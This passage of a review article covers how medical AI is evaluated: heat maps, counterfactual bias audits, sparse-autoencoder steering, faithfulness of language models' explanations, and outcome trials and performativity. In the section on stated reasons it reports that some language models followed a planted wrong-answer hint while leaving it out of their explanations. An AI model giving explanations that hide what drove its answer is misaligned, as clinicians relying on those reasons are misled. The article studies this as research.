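Even an accurate heat map protects patients only if the person looking at it recognises the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive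 pulmonary disease was a cause.

Participants first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see heat maps with the predictions. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density.

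Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| Model | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. But even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. Most of that loss came from participants accepting diagnoses that the patients did not have.

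Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was focusing on the wrong areas. The participants were answering a web survey and might have been more careful, or more rushed, with a patient in front of them. Each also saw only three biased predictions. Someone with the model's output for a thousand patients could have sorted it by age and found the jump at 80 without any heat map.

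Later studies of heat maps have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI prediction (87.7%) and then with a heat map as well (88.5%). The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could also explain some of it because the heat map always came last.

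Hatherley and colleagues report that Senoner and colleagues found a clearer benefit from saliency maps. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the maps than with the AI output alone. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The result may differ from Jabbour's because the task was different. A lesion is in one place, so a radiologist can check the spot the map highlights. When a map highlights bone in a patient with respiratory failure, the reader has to work out what the model is doing wrong.

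### Changing one fact and comparing outputs

A changed-fact test is an experiment in which the auditor runs the model on two descriptions of a patient that differ in one respect, such as race or income, and repeats this for many patients. A consistent difference between the outputs must come from the changed fact. The test suits language models well because they accept free text and it doesn't require access to their weights, which vendors rarely release.

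*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who wrote 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, keeping the clinical facts the same, and ran them through nine language models, producing more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

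*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the answers of three Chinese models shifted with patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, in patterns that varied by model and task. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

The direction of a bias can be hard to guess. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, gave a version of GPT-5 30,618 choices between two patients who both needed a scarce resource, such as a fast appointment at a specialist clinic. They told the model in its instructions that the two patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. A model that considered only these factors would have picked each patient about half the time.

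| Patient | Compared with | Estimated chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status professional | Hourly service worker | 30.5% |

GPT-5 disfavoured donors and prominent patients, whereas hospitals have a history of favouring them. An auditor who had checked only for discrimination against Black patients would have found none and might have missed the model's other preferences. GPT-5 also picked whichever patient was presented first 76.6% of the time, and the researchers corrected these estimates for that. The study design probably makes the preferences look larger than they would be in practice. Even a slight preference can decide the choice when two patients are identical in every way that matters,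 but on a real waiting list one of them is usually sicker.

Effects were far smaller when the models had a scan to interpret. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays with different labels for race and sex. All three models changed their recommendations, but by less than 6% of one step on scales such as a five-step rating of how invasive the treatment should be. Pairs of models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more than expected by chance, scoring between 0.009 and 0.159 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A patient's treatment would therefore have depended much more on which model the dentist used than on any label.

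Saravi and colleagues also found no neutral version to compare against, because some models produced different outputs when a form listed race and sex as "not stated" than when it left those fields out. They did not check the diagnoses against the correct answers, so their results show that the labels had an effect but not whether the effect made the recommendations worse.

Changing a label is a weaker test when the rest of the record carries the same information. An auditor can replace "Black" with "white" in a note, but the patient's neighbourhood, the insurance and a clinician's choice of words stay the same. This problem is harder to avoid with X-rays. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, recount the finding that neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, which their developers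 neither intended nor expected. Deleting race from the record therefore doesn't remove it from the data, and a test that changes only the record could show no effect even if the network is responding to race in the image.

A network may be able to infer a patient's race without using it to detect pneumonia. An auditor would have to compare the network's errors across groups of patients or examine its internal computations to find out whether it does.

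### Features inside image and language models

A single intermediate value in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. To make these values readable, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a set of features, few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the images or text that activate it. They can then test whether a feature affects the output by raising or lowering it while the model runs, which is called steering.

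Sparse autoencoders have had some success with medical scans. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that the features they extracted were easier to interpret than the raw values of a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept only ten features per image and recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance. A doctor could read ten labels, but the rest of the performance depends on information those features leave out, which could include a harmful pattern.

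Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for features linked to race in two small language models from Google. They used hospital discharge notes for Black and white patients. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The features' existing labels were sometimes useless for medicine. For example, a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements.

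A single feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on the words "African American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Ahsan and Wallace then increased the feature's activation while the models classified patients by whether they were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing the activation of a corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

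This result is strong evidence that the models had learned a harmful association, which nobody could have found by reading the weights. The size of the effect means less, because the researchers chose how far to raise the feature partly based on how many "yes" answers that produced.

The association was harder to remove than to find. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black, and switching off the feature reduced this to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging from notes whether a patient was at risk of a condition, switching off all the race features they had found changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tasks.

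Race may be spread across many parts of a network and mixed with medical concepts. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which information about gender was concentrated in the middle layers, where researchers could reliably alter it, while information about race was more dispersed. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), researchers reversed the sign of the individual values most active for race and ethnicity, but the biased behaviour persisted.

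In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the hazards. A simple classifier using the model's intermediate values distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers concluded that these values contained nearly all the information needed to flag the hazards, but that the model failed to act on it.

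The study may have overestimated how much information the model had about hazards. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real messages would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues then tried to use the internal information to correct the missed hazards. Steering 20 features from a sparse autoencoder corrected none of the 79 hazards that Qwen had missed. The best method pushed the model's internal values towards those it had when it caught a hazard. This corrected 19 of the 79 but made the model miss 4 that it had caught. The second model was built around labelled medical concepts. Changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of its 85 missed hazards but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. This was no better than changing concepts at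 random.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It derives concepts from clinical notes using the billing codes that experts assigned to those notes, and reports that steering a model along these concepts meaningfully improved its performance in simulated clinical use. Learning features from medical labels may work better than labelling the features afterwards, but it limits the audit to concepts that have a billing code, which excludes observations such as a doctor seeming worried.

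### A language model's stated reasons

A doctor who asks a language model why it gave an answer will nearly always get a fluent reply. That reply is more generated text, and it may leave out what drove the answer. In Ahsan and Wallace's experiment, the models generated explanations for their predictions that a patient might become belligerent. The researchers had changed only the race feature, but none of the explanations mentioned race.

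Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without access to its internals by adding something to the prompt that could sway its answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the addition. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers added a line to 100 medical exam questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases, but followed it about as often as the other two.

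Exam questions rarely come with the answer written underneath, and a model might reasonably treat that answer as an instruction. But a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect. If the model's explanation then cited only the symptoms, the doctor could not tell that the model had copied the diagnosis from the letter.

Another test is to remove the facts a model cites and see whether its answer changes. In Afolabi and colleagues' version, the models listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions, and removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

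These figures probably exaggerate how often the reasons are false. Suppose a question lists three findings, any two of which are enough to make the diagnosis. A model that used all three would give the same answer if any one were removed, so it would score zero on this test. The same problem may explain an odd result in Bolla and colleagues' study, where the cited concepts seemed to matter less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Easy questions tend to have more clues than necessary, and low-confidence answers can change after any small edit.

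Removing steps did slightly more harm than good, lowering accuracy across all the questions by 1 to 5 points. Afolabi and colleagues, however, argue that it helped more than it harmed, which would suggest that the steps were unnecessary. They calculate separate rates for the questions a model initially got right and those it got wrong, and GPT-5 got only 8 of the 100 wrong.

A hospital might try to catch bad reasoning by asking a second model. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. A single model that answered the same question ten times also cited mostly different concepts each time, so much of the difference in cited concepts between models could come from wording, or from which of several good reasons a model happened to list.

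*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that grading an explanation for accuracy and completeness cannot show whether it is faithful, because a model can give good reasons that played no part in its answer. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as adding a hint or removing a fact. The review found no such test that both used free-text answers and followed a patient's case over time, which is how doctors would use these models.

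### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Attributions and heat maps are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model makes its prediction. Critics argue that they give false reassurance. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called them a "false hope" for health care because they do not reliably show when a model is wrong. Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold", saying that they satisfy doctors' wish to engage with a model's reasoning without improving their understanding of it.

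Rudin, a computer scientist, argues more generally that a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, so nobody would need the original. In her view, any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read without a separate explanation.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's calculation. Scientists learn a great deal from simplified models they know are false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. They cite Senoner's results with radiologists and an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They accept that explanations can make users overconfident, and suggest measures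 such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's. Hatherley is not opposed to readable models, having co-written *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

The comparison with science is weaker than it looks. An engineer who ignores air resistance usually knows roughly how large the error will be, but a heat map comes with no estimate of how far it departs from the network's calculation for a particular patient. The comparison with colleagues has a similar weakness, since a doctor can question a colleague further and learn over the years when to trust them.

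The defence is stronger as an argument that explanations help doctors use a model that mostly works. Senoner's results support this, and the small gain that Jabbour's participants made with the standard model supports it weakly. But Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably expose a model that has learned something harmful. For a hospital trying to protect patients from an unknown flaw, that limitation matters more than a few points of accuracy.

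Rudin's alternative is most convincing for models that use a limited number of recorded facts. Zeng and colleagues write that readable models sacrifice some predictive performance, but the additive pneumonia model sacrificed none. A readable model of a chest X-ray is much harder to imagine, because its inputs are pixels, and even a short formula would first need a network to recognise a shadow or an enlarged heart. Hatherley and colleagues recommend that hospitals introduce opaque models cautiously and reversibly, and keep checking their performance.

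## The case for judging a model by its outcomes

Hatherley and colleagues treat checking an opaque model's performance as a precaution. Some philosophers think such checks are most of what matters, and that a hospital with good evidence that a model helps patients does not need an explanation of its weights. Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism, a word philosophers also use for the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

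### London's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments even though nobody knows how they work.
2. What justifies these treatments is evidence that patients benefit.
3. Researchers can collect the same sort of evidence about a model.
4. So a model's opacity is not, on its own, a reason to reject it.

London, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, gives the examples of aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other writers add penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

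London also warns against favouring readable models for their own sake. Suppose an opaque model detects sepsis in 85 of every 100 patients who have it, and a readable model detects it in 80. A hospital that chooses the readable model will miss five more patients in every 100, and it should be able to name a benefit that outweighs this. Without one, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Patients may well agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings.

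The warning is about accuracy, but London's argument depends on benefit. In the Copenhagen trial, accurate alerts about cardiac arrests did not significantly improve dispatchers' performance. A high AUC, like a promising laboratory result for a new drug, is a reason to run a trial. Taken strictly, London's argument would not justify using a model supported only by its accuracy on old records.

### How far a model resembles a drug

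Although doctors don't know how lithium steadies mood, they know which substance is in the tablet, that the kidneys clear it, that dehydration can raise it to poisonous levels, and how to measure it in the blood, so they know which patients to watch. Hospitals often know much less about which patients a model is likely to fail.

The comparison with drugs also doesn't justify secrecy. Nobody can yet fully explain how lithium works, but Epic's deterioration index is a logistic regression, and the company could publish its weights now.

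Grote's main objection is that drug trial results carry over to new places better than a model's test results do. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's performance can change if a hospital labels its data differently, treats different kinds of patients or uses another camera. Grote describes a study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined neural networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A hospital that positioned its patients differently could not have counted on the published accuracy.

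Vendors also change their software without renaming it. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is a different kind of model from version 1, so a trial of one would provide little evidence about the other.

A reliabilist can answer that drugs also work differently in different patients, and that a hospital can test a model on its own wards. Readable models have the same problem. The head-injury formula is short enough to check by hand, but its constant of −4.77 could still be wrong for a hospital that sees milder injuries. The objection implies that outcome evidence applies less widely and goes out of date sooner, which makes it more expensive to gather, but it does not show that researchers cannot get it.

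Grote accepts that an opaque model can work well in new settings, and that a transparent one can fail to. Developers could train on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading cues such as the text on an X-ray. He doubts that either would be enough in medicine, where datasets are fairly small and there are too many such cues to remove them all. He prefers networks with some readable parts, such as one that reads mammograms using the case-based reasoning of radiologists.

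Knowing how a calculation works can also help a doctor predict where it will go wrong. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, give an example from heart tracings. The QT interval is roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover, and a long one can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The interval gets shorter as the pulse rises, so the machine corrects it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's formula divides it by the cube root.

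Consider a patient with a pulse of 100, or 0.6 seconds between beats, and a measured interval of 360 milliseconds:

- Bazett: 360 / √0.6 ≈ 465 milliseconds
- Fridericia: 360 / ∛0.6 ≈ 427 milliseconds

With a QTc cutoff of 460 milliseconds, a doctor using Bazett's formula might withhold a drug that a doctor using Fridericia's would give. Bazett's formula overcorrects at high heart rates, so a doctor who knows the machine uses it can be suspicious of a long reading in a feverish patient. If a neural network had a similar fault, the hospital might learn of it only from the patients it affected.

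This advantage depends on someone examining the formula. Mangalam and Kiyono note that clinicians may not know which of these formulas their machine uses, even though any medical student could learn them in minutes. They also accept that researchers can probe an opaque model by changing its inputs and studying its failures. A plausible mechanism does not guarantee that a treatment works, and medicine has abandoned many treatments that had one but failed in trials. Knowing the mechanism is most useful for deciding which patients and hospitals to check more closely.

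### Reasons that doctors and patients can use

Some ethicists object that evidence of benefit is not enough when the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. Grote cites McDougall, and Bjerring and Busch, as worrying that opaque models stop patients from taking part properly in the decision and so bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide for them.

Clinicians disagreed widely about the risk threshold for operating aggressively on ovarian tumours, and a woman who hopes to have children might reasonably choose a higher one than a woman who does not. If the software displays only "operate", whoever set the threshold has made that choice for her. She can make it herself if her doctor tells her that her risk is 15% and explains what each kind of mistake would mean. The estimate has to be well calibrated, but it could come from an opaque model.

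Grote also doubts that patients need an explanation of each output. He thinks asking them to interpret charts and statistical summaries would burden them too much. He suggests giving them general information about how the model works, either on a consent form or in conversation with the doctor. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable output does not determine what the doctor should do.

A model's reasons matter more when someone present knows the record is wrong. If an ambulance crew had recorded a seizure for the woman who fell on the stairs, her estimated risk would have been 23% instead of 11%. If her husband then explained that she had only been shivering, the doctor could find the 0.84 for a seizure in the list of weights and subtract it. A doctor with an opaque model could rerun it on the corrected record, if the software allowed this, but might not realise the entry was worth correcting.

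Doctors can learn from outcome evidence how often a model is wrong, but when they disagree with it, they have to decide whether it is wrong about the patient in front of them. Grote argues that this is hard if they cannot see whether the model's inputs make medical sense, especially with a rare disease. He adds that junior doctors tend to defer to a model's output, which could keep them from becoming experts.

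Jabbour's experiment with heat maps suggests that attaching an explanation to an opaque model may not help much with this. The objection is a stronger argument for using short models that doctors can follow from input to output, where such models exist.

### When staff make better use of a readable model

Hatherley and colleagues use London's own standard to argue against him. If patient outcomes are what matter, a hospital has to consider how staff respond to a model as well as how accurate it is. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

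If staff act on 60% of the opaque sepsis model's correct warnings, 51 of the 85 patients it identifies get early treatment. The readable model identifies only 80, but it would lead to early treatment for more patients if staff acted on at least 64% of its correct warnings. At 75%, 60 patients would get early treatment.

Some clinicians do not want maximum accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews that Cai and colleagues conducted with pathologists, who examine tissue samples. Some pathologists wanted software to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves, and one said it did not have to be very accurate for that.

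These are good reasons to expect that a less accurate model could sometimes help patients more, but Hatherley and colleagues do not cite a trial in which one did. Staff who trust a readable model more may also follow more of its false alarms. And sometimes, as with the additive pneumonia model, the readable model is no less accurate than the opaque one.

They say that always favouring accuracy could be a "lethal prejudice" too, but a trial that compared the two sepsis models on patients' survival ought to satisfy both them and London. They disagree mainly over which model a hospital should choose when nobody has run such a trial.

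### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to count the trials that measured patient outcomes, starting with every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
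| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Article in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes included death, serious illness, hospital readmission, daily functioning and quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters to the patient. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the trials.

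Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the 510(k) pathway, through which most of these devices reach the US market. A company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually does not require a new trial. The older device may not have had a trial either. Insurers may then pay for the device even if no one has shown that it improves outcomes, so the company has little reason to run a trial that would cost money and might produce an unwelcome result.

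The figure of three is probably too low. To find trials, the researchers collected registration numbers from the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device, but some summaries were not accessible. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical articles, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality". They did not systematically look for unregistered studies. This method could easily miss a trial that a university or health service starts after a device is on sale, like the large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening.

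A trial counted as patient-centred only if its main outcome was, so one that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome did not qualify. The text describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that they follow patients forward from enrolment, but the breakdown lists four as retrospective. The count also shows only what the trials measured, not whether the three devices helped anyone.

An earlier count also found few trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found reports of a randomised trial for six. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of ten patient-centred trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of devices.

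Not every device needs a trial of this kind. If a program measures the size of a heart chamber, a cardiologist can check the result by measuring the chamber on the screen. The comparison with drugs is fairer for a device that influences who goes home or who gets treated. In the United States, companies must provide substantial evidence that a new drug works before selling it. London's argument does not justify using an opaque device of this kind until someone has gathered comparable evidence for it.

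### Automated alerts in eleven New Jersey hospitals

Researchers can gather evidence about patient outcomes on a large scale. In 2026, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of Epic's deterioration index at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. Pennic (2026) describes the system in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. A score above 60 sent a "red alert" straight to the rapid response team's phones. The software held back the alert if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

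The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The rapid response team came during 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

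Those death rates correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of dying. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so some of the raw improvement probably came from treating patients who were less seriously ill. An 18% fall in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or roughly one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. This would be a large benefit if the alerts caused it.

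A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of everything else that changed. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 notice from an association of nurse leaders, mentions that the hospital group had also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for learning from patients' deaths. The hospital group was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that the move was due to finish in October 2024. The mix of patients counted as high-risk may have changed too. If nurses took more measurements after the launch, more patients who were not very ill could have briefly scored above 60, which would lower the death rate among high-risk patients without saving anyone.

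The researchers think the benefit probably came from staff training, greater awareness and the alerts working together, not from the index alone. O'Mahony, one of the senior authors, said it was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". This explanation fits the index's modest ability to rank patients.

It also makes the result harder to transfer. Gallo and colleagues studied the same index on four general medicine wards at Stanford, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to confer. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should have been about equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold would probably be due to the alert and the response to it. This design rules out other causes better than a before-and-after comparison does, but it mainly covers patients near the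 threshold. The Stanford researchers counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas at RWJBarnabas a visit from the rapid response team was the treatment. A third hospital that bought the index would have to choose one of these responses, or devise its own, before it could expect either result.

Warning systems can also be tested in randomised trials. NEJM Journal Watch summarises the trial of CONCERN, the system based on how nurses chart their patients, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Because the researchers assigned units at random, a new record system or a sepsis campaign is much less likely to explain the difference.

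### A language-model assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to a language model whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the clinician has read it, but the clinician still makes the decision.

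*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or for Penda Health, which runs the clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

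The doctors judged care from written notes, which the assistant also checks. Errors in taking a patient's history fell the most, by 32%, but a reviewer cannot always tell whether a clinician asked better questions or wrote down more of the answers. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the visits, and its ratings showed a larger improvement than the doctors' did.

The study also suggests why fewer errors might not lead to many more recoveries. Korom and colleagues estimate that the assistant prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. If that was a 16% reduction, about a third of visits without the assistant contained such an error, yet only about one patient in 23 reported not feeling better. Many of the errors must have been minor, or the patients recovered despite them.

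A randomised trial followed between April and July 2025. It enrolled 9,691 patients, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the assistant and 51 to use the same record system without it, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

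The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, so neither number is firm evidence that the assistant helped or harmed recovery. Treatment failure was also rare, with 196 cases in all. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 27,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a 23% reduction from a 2% failure rate. It would need more to account for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

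The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that researchers found better notes and clinical decisions and attributed no serious adverse events to the assistant. A hospital would call the assistant a success if it accepted doctors' ratings of care as evidence, but would have to call the benefit unproven if it accepted only patient outcomes.

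Some benefits may also take longer than fourteen days to show. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and says she would have missed it without the assistant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, started medication and may refer the child for surgery. If the infant had gone home undiagnosed, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and the visit would then have counted as a success.

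## Why recorded outcomes can mislead

The Nairobi trial could compare patients whose clinicians had the assistant with patients whose clinicians did not. A hospital that runs a model on every patient has no second group. It usually checks the model's predictions against recorded outcomes, but staff may have acted on those predictions before the outcomes occurred.

Suppose a model flags a ward patient as likely to die. She might live if staff respond to the alert and die if they don't, but the record will show only the outcome that occurred. Her counterfactual outcome is the one she would have had if staff had made the other decision. Performativity is the effect a prediction has on the outcome it predicts by influencing the patient's care.

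Although the term "performativity" is recent, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to research from the 1980s on diagnostic tests. Doctors often used a test's result to decide who needed a biopsy, so nobody learned how many people with a negative result had the disease. Performativity also resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, except that the model prompts the care that hides the risk.

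### A successful model can look worse

In an invented example, a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Those 100 each have a 40% risk of dying without extra care, and the other 900 each have a 5% risk. The hospital first runs the model without alerts, then switches them on. The alerts lead to extra care that halves the risk for flagged patients.

| | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
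| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among the 900 unflagged | 45 | 45 |
| All deaths | 85 | 65 |
| Share of deaths that the model had flagged | 47% | 31% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Because the alerts saved 20 people, every measure of the model's accuracy that depends on the flagged patients got worse, even though the model had not changed.

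A hospital with only the right-hand column could not tell whether the alerts had worked, because it would have the same numbers if they did nothing and the flagged patients had a 20% risk all along. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict a 20% risk for such patients. With an alert threshold of 30%, it would stop flagging them, and their risk would go back up to 40%.

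Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published hospital model's past predictions and changed the patient records as if doctors had treated more of the patients it flagged and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's AUC fell further when doctors acted more often and when their treatment worked better. In a separate simulation, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. As a result, the measured share of flagged patients who had the predicted event was about 65% lower than it would have been without the alerts.

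The death rate among unflagged patients is 5% in both columns. Ansari and colleagues show that this rate stays reliable if the model changes care only through its alerts, so a hospital can still use it to look for patients the model misses. The rate would become unreliable if nurses checked patients less often because the model hadn't flagged them.

### A harmful model can look accurate

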